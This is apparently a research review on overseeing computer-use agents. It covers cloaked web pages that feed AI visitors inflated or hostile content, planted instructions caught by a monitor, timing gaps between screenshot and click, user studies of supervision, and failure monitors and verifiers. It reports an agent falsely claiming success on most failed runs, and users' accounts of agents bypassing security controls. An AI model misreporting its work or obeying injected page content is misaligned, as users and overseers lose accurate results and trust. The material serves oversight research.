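A website can also send the agent a different page from the one it sends a person. CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content* describes tests from October 2025 in which SPLX, an AI security company, built a website for a fictional designer. People who opened it got an ordinary professional biography, while AI tools from OpenAI and Perplexity got a hostile one.

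In another test, models scored five fictional job candidates from their web pages. The weakest candidate came last when the models read the version of her page meant for people, but first by ten points when the page showed AI visitors an inflated CV. A user who followed the link to check would have found the normal page. Ivan Vlahov of SPLX told CyberScoop that the error then "feels like a hallucination".

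A live view works well when a website shows agents a different page from the one it shows people. The stream comes from the agent's browser and shows the page the agent received. If a hotel quoted agents a higher cancellation fee, the traveller would see that fee, while somebody who opened the same address on their own phone the next day might not.

The tests show that sites can easily serve agents a different page, but not that they commonly do. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that nearly all the browsing agents it tested on users' own machines had stable fingerprints, combinations of browser properties that a website can read and use to recognise them. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of web tracking, found that agents' visits contained activity missing from human visits. It also found that how often sites refused access depended largely on the automation software. Neither study shows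 how often sites change their prices or terms for agents.

### The gap between screenshot and click

Even if the agent and the person see identical content, they don't see it at the same time. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between capturing a screenshot and sending the resulting action on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Ten tasks with one model are a small sample, but Xu cites a similar range, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, for agents on Android phones.

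During that 6.51-second gap, a stream at ten frames per second shows the person about 65 frames, and the model uses none of them. The person therefore knows more about the page's current state than the agent does, and may not realise it. If a warning appears on the hotel's page two seconds after the screenshot, the traveller will naturally assume the agent has seen it too.

Xu then tested what happens when the screen changes during the gap. In one set of 45 trials, a program running on the same desktop covered a "Place Order" button with another window one second after the screenshot. Every click hit the new window, and Claude consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order", which was honest given the screenshot it had seen.

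The proposed defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first. It blocks the click if any of the following is true:

- The area of 160 by 160 pixels around the target looks too different.
- More than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably.
- A new window has a title containing a word such as "security" or "warning".

The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. It blocked the click in all 180 trials in which the screen visibly changed, and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs. Thirty runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The threshold of 0.2% of a 1920 by 1080 display is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A small animated advertisement could change more pixels than that and cause the check to block a valid click. Xu set the thresholds on a quiet Linux desktop and expects other desktops to need their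 own.

The check is almost useless against invisible changes to the page. It blocked one of 45 clicks affected by such changes, and only because an unrelated flicker triggered it. A person watching the display would have missed these changes too. Xu suggests also checking the page's structure but leaves this for future work.

### Four events and four failures

Knowing that an action took 6.5 seconds doesn't tell a reviewer why it failed. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, divide the delay using four events. In a *change*, something relevant to the task changes on the screen. In an *observation*, a new picture becomes available to the software controlling the agent. At the *decision*, the action becomes final. At *receipt*, the application receives it. Depending on the order of these events, an agent can fail in four ways:

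| Failure | What goes wrong | Example on the hotel's page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | A notice about a fee opens and closes between two screenshots |
| Stale | A newer picture is available before the decision, but the agent uses the old one | The bookings change places, and the model still answers from the first screenshot |
| Invalidated | The action is right at the decision and wrong at receipt | The bookings change places just after the harness sends the click |
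| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has passed | Free cancellation ends while the model is deciding |

These problems have different remedies. An agent that misses things has to observe the screen more often. That helps an agent with stale decisions only if a new picture can change an action it is already preparing. If actions arrive late, the whole process has to be faster.

To separate these causes, Chen and Wang built a set of five small tasks called ChronotopeGym and ran them under three conditions. In *Paused*, the task stops while the agent thinks. In *Live*, the task continues, and an action counts only if it is still right when the application receives it. *Replay* shows the agent the same changing pictures as Live, on the same schedule, but still accepts a response that was valid at the start. If an agent does well in Replay but badly in Live, it failed because the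 task had moved on before its action arrived, not because the changing pictures confused it.

One agent, which used separate models to plan and to locate targets, succeeded in 96% of Replay runs and 29% of Live runs. In a task where the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, the open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in Paused and Replay and never in Live. The notification lasted four seconds, and the model took 5.3 seconds to respond.

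The same model also failed on some tasks where it met the deadline. When it had to click a moving balloon, or buy or sell according to a signal that reversed, its score fell from 100% in Replay to 0% in Live because the balloon had moved or the right order had changed from buying to selling. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this well. The original OSWorld, for example, lets the desktop keep running while the model thinks, but a late action doesn't affect the score.

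### Updating a pending click

Chen and Wang also built a controller that keeps observing while the model works. Before an action becomes final, the controller can keep it, update its details, or ask the model to decide again. They compared these three responses over 100 trials each with Qwen3.8-27B:

| Task | Change while the model decides | Keep the action | Ask the model again | Update the action |
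| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click a balloon | Drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Click a balloon | Drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Click a balloon | Jumps 96 pixels once | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Type a login code | A new code replaces it | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Click "Continue" | A banner pushes the button down | 0% | not reported | 100% |

Updating a click took about a thousandth of a second, while asking the model again added up to 6.1 seconds. Because of that delay, the new click missed the slowly drifting balloon, which the original click would have hit. Asking again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still, as most web pages probably do.

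The results are clear-cut partly because the tasks are simple. Chen and Wang wrote separate update rules for each task, so the controller already had a built-in way to find the balloon or the code. Updating also can't help when the action is no longer right, as with the trading signal, or when the screen changes after the final check. Because they scripted every change, the results don't show how often a real page changes at a bad moment.

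### When the booking list reorders

Suppose the hotel lists the most recently updated booking first. The "Cancel booking" button for March is at (640, 352) and the one for April is at (640, 412). The traveller asks the agent to cancel the second booking, meaning April.

1. At 0 seconds, the harness takes a screenshot with March first and April second.
2. At 2 seconds, the hotel assigns a room for April, and April moves to the top of the list.
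3. At 6.5 seconds, the agent's click arrives at (640, 412), which is now the button for March.

The agent chose the right button from an old screenshot, but the button had moved by the time it clicked. The traveller, who had watched the new order for 4.5 seconds (about 45 frames), would probably conclude that the agent had ignored the dates. A reviewer who marked the click on the saved screenshot would see it land exactly on April and might blame the hotel.

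Xu's check might not catch this. The two buttons look identical, so if the dates are more than 80 pixels from the centre of the button, the area around the target barely changes. The rest of the page differs only in two short pieces of text, which may come to about a thousand pixels, well under the 4,100 needed to block the click. The confirmation dialog would give the agent another chance to notice the problem, if it shows the dates and the agent reads it before confirming.

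An updated click would be safe only if the controller had stored that "the second booking" meant April when the traveller asked, and searched the newest picture for April. If it searched for "the second booking" instead, it would find March.

Agents that don't use coordinates are less exposed. An element reference such as ref_9 stays with the April button if the site moves the whole row. But some sites leave the buttons in place and swap the text around them, and then clicking ref_9 would cancel the March booking. A script that finds the row by its dates searches the page when it runs, so it would still press the April button, but one that selects by position, with `.nth(1)`, would press the March button. A service call with booking number H-4821 doesn't depend on the order of the list.

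### Records that restore a common view

A reviewer can work out what happened in the hotel example if the harness keeps the exact input to the model, the times of the main events, and a screenshot taken after the action.

The model's exact input is whatever the harness sent, even if that was a shrunken screenshot or a pruned listing. A link to the page can't replace a copy of that input, because the site may show the reviewer something else. With the copy, the reviewer can increase the screenshot's contrast to reveal faint text, or search the listing for text that doesn't appear in the screenshot.

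The times show how old the agent's information was. Chen and Wang record, for each action, when the observation behind it was captured. A harness can do the same and add the time at which it sent the click, though it may not know exactly when the website received it. For the hotel example, the log could look like this:

```
10:02:00.0  Observation 14 captured
10:02:06.4  Frame before click: April first, March second
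10:02:06.5  left_click (640, 412), based on observation 14
10:02:06.9  Frame after click: dialog "Cancel 14–16 March?"
```

The frame after the click shows that the wrong dialog opened, and the frame before the click shows why. Including the earlier frame adds little overhead because Xu's check already captures it, in about 0.05 seconds.

A live view could use the same records. Beside the stream, it could show the picture the model is working from, labelled "4 seconds old", so the traveller would know that the agent hadn't yet seen the new order.

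## Can people catch errors by watching or reviewing?

Even if the traveller sees exactly what the agent saw, and when, they still have to notice that the next click will cancel the wrong booking. User studies suggest that people notice obvious errors but often approve a wrong action when the agent carries it out neatly. A human watcher is therefore a less dependable safeguard than some people assume.

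*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference among 36 people working with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs visibly failed a test, while others had a defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some had checked the program, but in ways that couldn't have exposed the defect. In the hotel task, a confirmation dialog left open is a visible failure, and a cancelled March booking is a silent one.

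Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large company, about the coding agents they use at work. The developers set limits and drafted plans with the agent before a run, but rarely monitored it during the run. They talked most about reviewing the result afterwards. In these reviews, several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.

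People make different mistakes when watching a run live, returning to it after doing something else, and reviewing it after it has finished.

### Watching live

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied live supervision in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each site had one dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, on the other eight.

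The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator's screen next to a text panel with its plan. They could pause the video, approve by letting it play, or disagree by skipping the rest, but they couldn't correct anything themselves.

Across the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their results table shows higher rates in 10, equal rates in four and lower rates in two. Only about 11 people did each task each way, so one person changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

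Much of the improvement probably came from Operator itself. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervised runs avoided the dark pattern at least 91% of the time in those 11 tasks, but only 54% of the time on average in the other five. People working alone avoided it 33% of the time in those five.

Participants owed some of their success to caution. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided dark patterns they hadn't recognised. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent, but it also stops some runs that would have ended well.

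Supervising also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Their comments help explain this small difference. One participant, whose agent had picked a product, said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the plan and the video, and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, which left them less attention for the page.

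A traveller who follows the pointer to "Cancel booking" could make the same mistake, confirming that the agent hit the button without comparing the dates in the two rows. Tang and colleagues suggest putting the agent's reasons and highlights on the page instead of in a second panel. On the hotel page, the live view could draw a box around the whole row and label it "About to cancel 14–16 March" before the click. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test such a display.

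### Coming back to a run

Most people who give an agent a slow task will do something else while it works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that can use a browser, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

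Magentic-UI gives users most of the tools they might want for supervising an agent. A text panel lists the task, the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions. The panel sits beside a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots, and an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. Users can edit the plan before the run, chat with the agent or take over the browser. The agent needs their approval for irreversible actions.

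In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time:

| Task | Completed attempts | Ended wrong | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent didn't scroll to the appetiser section |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family | 12 | 10 | The agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it |

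People can miss an error even when the evidence is on screen. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, although the live browser showed the actual cart.

In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price in six runs. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three then got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

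The 10 wrong results out of 12 therefore include errors that people saw but couldn't get the agent to fix. The figure measures how well the person and the agent did together, not how many errors people overlooked. For somebody relying on the answer, an error is equally bad whether or not the person working with the agent noticed it.

Participants liked using screenshots to catch up, but nine of the 12 found parts of the record too long, repetitive or hard to relate to meaningful steps. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Participants also wanted to see how a revised plan differed from the old one, and to return to a faulty step, correct it and continue from there.

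A person coming back to a run therefore needs a short account of what has changed since they left, with links to the evidence. The traveller's could be two lines, "Opened the cancellation dialog for 14–16 March" and "Waiting for your approval", plus the screenshot of the dialog. The full list of clicks should still be available, but it shouldn't be the first thing they see.

### Reviewing a finished run

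In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter ways to present a finished run. They made the summaries by hand and linked each to annotated screenshots. For the hotel task, the three might look like this:

- **Flowchart.** Boxes joined by arrows read "Open bookings", "Find second booking", "Cancel" and "Confirm".
- **Citation.** A short text explains the result, and its underlined phrases open the supporting screenshots.
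- **Specification.** A checklist shows whether the agent met each requirement, such as "Cancelled the second booking". Below it is a list of assumptions, such as "'Second' means second on the page".

Participants judged whether the agent's answer was right. With some tasks, the researchers also accepted the reply that there wasn't enough information.

| Summary | Correct judgment of wrong answers | Correct judgment of right answers | Average time |
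| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so easier tasks could account for some of the differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the agent's approach but not how the agent carried it out. A run that cancelled March would have the same flowchart as one that cancelled April.

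The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and images. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the runs had produced wrong answers. Participants could use a browser and had about five minutes per answer.

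| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, then shrinks the quotient slightly to correct for a small sample. Confidence after a missed error rose by 1.18 points and the spread was about 1.34, which gives 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

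Each interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so we can't tell from this study whether the interface improves accuracy. The interval for time includes zero, so the 41 seconds saved could be due to chance. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of errors with each interface, 13 of the 24 wrong answers they judged. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because they rejected no right answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary trace. The rise in false confidence is based on only 11 missed errors per interface.

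Reviewing still helped somewhat. Half of all the answers were wrong, compared with about a third of those that participants approved. At the same detection rate, a reviewer would cut an agent's error rate from 10% to about 5%. The benefit may well be smaller in everyday use, because many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, and several wanted a lighter way to check because they wouldn't normally make that effort. People may also become careless when an agent performs well. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they no longer checked after seeing the system do a good job.

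Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the checklist from the agent's account of what it had done, so a false claim of success got a green tick. If the booking list had reordered and the agent had cancelled the March booking by mistake, the checklist could still have shown a tick next to "Cancelled the second booking". The researchers suspect that such ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

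### Errors that users expect to miss

Users' reports are a poor guide to how often agents fail, because people can report only what they notice and remember. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compared the failures users remembered with those they recognised. They compiled a list of 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent reporting actions it never took, from 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly in communities about coding agents and language models. They then surveyed 73 experienced users.

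When Mittal and colleagues asked participants for an example of a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 kinds. When participants read prepared scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each kind. For example, nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it said they had encountered it.

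Participants also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. The correlation between the rankings for seriousness and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. The failures they considered serious but hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and falsely reporting an action. Participants were judging written scenarios, so these results don't measure what people catch. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't take a lack of complaints as proof that an agent is reliable.

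### Supervising several agents

A person who supervises several agents has even less time to notice an error in any one run. If the traveller watches five agents in turn for ten seconds each, each agent works unwatched for 40 seconds out of every 50. Xu measured 6.5 seconds per action, so an agent could take about six actions in that time, more than enough to open the cancellation dialog and confirm the cancellation.

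Reading the logs instead doesn't solve this, because a person reading continuously would fall behind even one agent. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, most commonly three. They didn't notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and they lost track of which session was doing what. A participant in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of the short waits while an agent works, similarly described "skipping between conversations". That study's tool, Sidecar, seemed to reduce the time people spent away from the agent's tab. But the participants had only one task, and staying on the tab doesn't mean checking the agent's work.

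To help developers supervise several agents at once, Long and colleagues built a planning tool, a log for each session and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without these aids. With the aids, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at the busiest point. They also said that keeping track took less effort, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

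A dashboard helps a person decide where to look, for example by putting agents that are waiting for approval at the top of the list. But an agent that cancels the wrong booking without flagging a problem will appear under "finished". Running more agents also produces more finished work to review, and a supervisor who works faster may approve more of it without catching more errors.

### Matching the display to the job

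The studies support different displays for the different jobs, though mostly through participants' comments and only rarely through measured gains in accuracy:

| Situation | Most useful display or log | What the person is likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching live | The page, with the next target and a short reason marked on it | Anything away from the agent's current target |
| Returning to a run | Changes since the person left, pending questions and linked screenshots | A decision the agent made while they were away |
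| Reviewing a finished run | Requirements, assumptions and missing information, linked to the full trace and saved result | One faulty step in a sensible plan |
| Supervising several agents | A list of stalled, waiting and finished runs, with a quick route to each trace | An agent that reports success but has made an error |

Mittal and colleagues also recommend short video replays after a run. A replay of the ten seconds around the cancellation would probably help a reviewer more than an hour of video, but somebody or something has to select those ten seconds.

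No study here compares the architectures by giving people the same tasks and errors with an agent that works from screenshots, one that works from page structure and one that makes direct calls. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the presentation of one agent's runs, Tang and colleagues used recordings of one agent, and the other studies mainly concern coding agents. A log entry that names the April booking should be easier to check than one that gives a pair of coordinates, but nobody has measured whether people catch more errors with it. It is also unknown whether people supervise an agent better with a visible desktop than with a good trace of a headless run.

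### Preferences that no check contains

Those who want to keep people involved can accept all of these findings and still argue that finding errors is only part of a person's job. A person also decides what counts as a good result, and often can't do so until the run is under way. An automatic check can only apply criteria that somebody has already given it.

In the first Magentic-UI study, aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations: the average, highest or weekend price. Some participants added items to their food order after seeing the menu. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough, though a strict check would have failed that result.

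The agent may also make unstated choices based on convenience. Only the user knew whether they lived in Washington State. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that they did for a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, and that they didn't for the aquarium, where claiming residency required ticking a box.

This reply is convincing, but it supports asking people to make decisions rather than relying on them to catch mistakes. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study were happy to let an agent fill in forms but wanted to make important choices themselves. One asked for the top three options before the agent went ahead. Magentic-UI users also welcomed clarifying questions, though two wanted them grouped into one interruption.

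In the hotel task, the agent could stop at the dialog and report that April is non-refundable while March can still be cancelled for free. The traveller might decide to keep April and cancel March instead. A check written from the original request would flag that as an error, and only the traveller could confirm that it wasn't.

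## Can software detect that the agent has failed?

A traveller who changes their mind at the confirmation dialog is a hard case for any automatic check. Most failures are simpler, because the agent hasn't done what the traveller asked. Software can look for these failures in how a run unfolds or in what it leaves behind. The easiest evidence to get is the agent's own report, which the basic loop accepts without checking.

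### The agent's own report

In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted 361 tasks from the revised OSWorld and fully completed 290. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, six ran out of steps, and the model provider's content filter stopped one. The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls.

The agent claimed success 331 times, and 267 of those claims (81%) were true. Because it completed 80% of all the tasks, its claims provided almost no information about whether it had succeeded. They were least reliable on long runs, with 88% true within the first ten steps compared with 41% after fifty steps.

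The agent's working text showed signs of trouble more often than its final report did. Phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" appeared in the working text of 59 of the 71 failed runs (83%) and 131 of the 290 successful ones (45%). In one run, the agent wrote that it had been going in circles and then reported success. Of the 64 final reports that falsely claimed success, only three mentioned any obstacle.

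The agent never declared failure, partly because its instructions contradict each other. They first tell it to declare failure as soon as it thinks a task is impossible. Later they tell it to do so only for unrecoverable errors, and not to question an earlier program's judgment that the task is feasible. That program correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks before the agent started, but let the other seven through. The agent falsely claimed success on all seven, though it had written that four of them were impossible. Clearer instructions might have led it to declare failure on some of those seven, but its other false claims were about tasks that were possible.

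Agents also differ in how often they declare failure. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker open model, did so 142 times on the same tasks. But only 45% of its claims of success were true, so its reports needed checking too.

### An alarm that runs alongside the agent

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, doesn't ask the agent anything. It uses data the harness already has and calculates six signals after each step:

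- how often the model's text in the last ten steps contained one of 16 phrases that suggest a change of approach;
- how many tokens the model produced;
- how unusual the step was in duration, amount of text and change on the screen, compared with successful steps of the same kind;
- how far the new screen differed from a prediction based on successful runs;
- how the run's steps were spread over the screens it had visited;
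- how new the current screen was, which lowers the risk score, because a run that stops reaching new screens is probably stuck.

CURA puts the signals on a common scale by subtracting each signal's average in successful runs and dividing by the signal's typical spread. If a successful step usually produces 100 tokens with a spread of 50, a step with 200 tokens gets a value of 2 for that signal. CURA then adds the six values to get the step's score, S(t).

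One odd step doesn't mean much, so CURA keeps a running sum:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + S(t) − k)

W starts at zero, and k is 0.5. Subtracting k at every step pulls W back towards zero while the run is ordinary, and the maximum keeps W from falling below zero, so a good start can't hide later trouble. Statisticians call this a CUSUM and have used it since the 1950s to detect changes in a process.

Suppose a cookie notice covers part of the hotel's page and the "Cancel booking" button doesn't respond. With invented scores, the first five steps might look like this:

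| Step | What happens | S(t) | W(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent opens the bookings page | 0.3 | max(0, 0 + 0.3 − 0.5) = 0 |
| 2 | It presses the button and nothing changes | 2.5 | 0 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 |
| 3 | It closes the notice and sees a new part of the page | −1.0 | 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 4 | It writes "not working" and presses the button again | 6.0 | 0.5 + 6.0 − 0.5 = 6.0 |
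| 5 | It writes at length and presses the button a third time | 5.5 | 6.0 + 5.5 − 0.5 = 11.0 |

Whether this raises an alarm depends on the threshold, which Kumar and colleagues calculated for three limits on false alarms. With a limit of 20%, the threshold is 5.47, and the alarm goes off at step 4. With a limit of 10%, the threshold is 16.97, so the run would need a sixth step with a score of about 6.5 to raise the alarm. With a limit of 5%, the threshold is 42.70.

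Setting the thresholds requires only successful runs, so a developer doesn't need to collect labelled failures. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it, testing at each level whether the false-alarm rate is below the limit with 95% confidence. It keeps the last threshold that passes. The test is deliberately strict, so with 290 successful runs and a limit of 10%, it accepts at most 20 false alarms (6.9%).

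This guarantee covers only successful runs like those used to set the threshold, and it does not predict how many failures the alarm will catch. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

### What the alarm catches

At the 10% limit, the alarm went off in 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones. In half of the failures it caught, at least 31 steps remained when it went off, which is plenty of time to intervene.

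Those are unusually long failures, though. The median failed run lasted only 23 steps in total. Long runs fail more often, so an alarm that merely counts steps or tokens is a serious competitor. Kumar and colleagues set thresholds for both in the same way:

| Limit on false alarms | Failures caught by CURA | By a running sum of tokens alone | By the number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 of 71 | 19 of 71 | 13 of 71 |
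| 10% | 30 of 71 | 24 of 71 | 24 of 71 |
| 20% | 43 of 71 | 27 of 71 | 33 of 71 |

At the 10% limit, the last method raises an alarm whenever a run reaches step 40. A developer could add that rule in one line and catch 24 failures, compared with CURA's 30. CURA has a clearer lead at the 20% limit. When tested on successful runs not used to fit the monitor or set the threshold, CURA caught 24%, 41% and 56% of failures at the three limits, slightly fewer than the table shows.

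The extra signals may add nothing to token count when judging a finished run. If a failed run and a successful run are picked at random, the failed one has the higher token count about 80% of the time. A score that combines eight of CURA's measurements ranks the pair correctly 83% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance.

The alarm works best when an agent struggles visibly. It caught 17 of the 28 failures in tasks involving several applications, but only two of the nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. Kumar and colleagues describe the missed runs as quick and tidy, ending in a confident claim of success.

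Cancelling the March booking by mistake would be this kind of failure. If the task takes three steps, the score has to average about 6.2 for the sum to reach 16.97 before the task ends. All six signals would have to be about one typical spread above normal at every step, and there is no reason to expect that when an agent smoothly cancels the wrong booking.

Behaviour also looks normal when the agent carries out a mistaken plan well. In one document task, the agent's edits would have scored 0.29 because they were based on wrong assumptions about the required style. The same agent scored 0.99 with the right assumptions, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. An agent that thinks "second" means the most recently made booking would look just as normal.

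Some warning signs appear before the first action. A ranking based on the time and text that the feasibility program needed placed a failed run above a successful one 69% of the time. This ranking is too weak for an alarm, but a developer could use it to decide which short runs to check more carefully afterwards.

### How many alarms would be real

In the study, 30 of the 49 alarms were real, or 61%. A user with a more reliable agent would see a lower share, because successful runs would produce most of the alarms. If p is the share of runs that fail, r the share of failures the alarm catches, and f the share of successful runs in which it goes off, then:

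share of alarms that are real = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The following estimate uses the study's values, r = 42.3% and f = 6.6%. It is only illustrative, because both values would probably change with another agent or other tasks.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 21 | 62 | 25% |
| 20% | 85 | 52 | 62% |
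| 50% | 211 | 33 | 87% |

If an agent failed on one run in 20, three out of four alarms would be false, and people might well start to ignore them. The absence of an alarm isn't very reassuring either, since 41 of the 312 runs without one in the study had failed. That is 13%, compared with 20% of all runs.

### A monitor for unsafe behaviour

A run can be unsafe without failing. If a web page tells the agent to forward the traveller's emails to a stranger, the agent may do so and still cancel the April booking correctly. ProjGuard, Contreras and colleagues' monitor, checks whether an agent has started to follow such planted instructions.

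It takes even less computing power than CURA, because it uses only the text the agent has written. After each step, it assigns every word the agent has written since the start of the run to one of 2,048 counters. It then multiplies the counters by fixed weights and adds the results to get a single number, z.

The weights come from 196 earlier runs labelled safe or unsafe. A standard method called linear discriminant analysis chooses the weights that push the averages of the two groups as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group. If the safe average is c₀ and the unsafe average is c₁, the risk is:

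risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(|z − c₀| − |z − c₁|))

The risk is 0.5 when z is equally far from both averages, and ProjGuard raises an alert above 0.6. Suppose the safe average, c₀, is 0 and the unsafe average, c₁, is 2. A run at z = 1.5 is 1.5 from the safe average and 0.5 from the unsafe one, so its risk is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, which triggers an alert. A run at z = 1.1 has a risk of 0.55 and continues.

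Contreras and colleagues tested ProjGuard on 784 desktop runs that contained planted instructions. When ProjGuard raised an alert, another model, GPT-5.4, proposed the agent's next action. This reduced the share of unsafe runs from 16% to 3% and raised the share of completed tasks from 59% to 65%. Having GPT-5.4 intervene at every step produced only slightly better results, with 2% of runs unsafe and 66% of tasks completed.

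This reportedly reduced the calls per task from 708 to 6 and the tokens from 35,000 to 300. The figures are supposed to include the agent's own calls, which is hard to believe because one screenshot can use more than 1,000 tokens. The reduction is probably large, but its size is uncertain.

The results measure the monitor and the intervention together, so they don't show how many unsafe runs ProjGuard detected. When the smaller GPT-5.4 mini intervened after alerts, 12% of runs were still unsafe. The 784 test runs were also variations on the same 50 tasks as the 196 used for fitting, and only 14 of those 196 were unsafe, so the weights may partly reflect the wording of particular planted instructions. More encouragingly, only 4% of runs were unsafe on 50 tasks from a different benchmark, with the same weights and threshold.

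None of this would help with the wrong hotel booking, because an agent that writes "I'll cancel the second booking" and then presses the button for the March booking has written nothing unsafe.

### Checking what the run left behind

Quick and tidy failures are easier to catch with a verifier, which can look at the finished result.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second agent to detect failure. This agent first finds out which applications and files the task involved, then turns the request into a list of requirements. For each requirement, it chooses what to inspect next, using pictures or short read-only queries, until it has either determined whether the requirement was met or used up its budget.

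VeriCUA separates three places where evidence can come from:

| Source | What the verifier can read | In the hotel task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | The agent's earlier screenshots, actions and text | The click, the dialog and the page afterwards |
| Current screen | A new screenshot or listing | The bookings page as it looks now |
| Persisted state | Files, databases and stored settings | The hotel's own record of the booking |

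VeriCUA also separates observations from claims. The agent's statement that it cancelled the booking is a claim, and so is a screenshot from before the click, because neither shows the effect of the click. VeriCUA can use claims to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement was met. When it has access to the machine, it judges a requirement met after one supporting observation of saved data, and unmet only after two separate observations against it. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, it abstains.

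Sun and colleagues compared it with two simpler verifiers on 361 OSWorld runs, about 44% of which had succeeded according to the benchmark's own checker. One verifier was a model that saw only the request and the final screenshot. The other was a script that a model wrote for each task to inspect the machine. All three used Gemini 3 Flash.

| | Final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
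| Failed runs it accepted | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Successful runs it accepted | 75.0% | 78.1% | 71.3% |
| Runs it decided | 100% | 100% | 78% |

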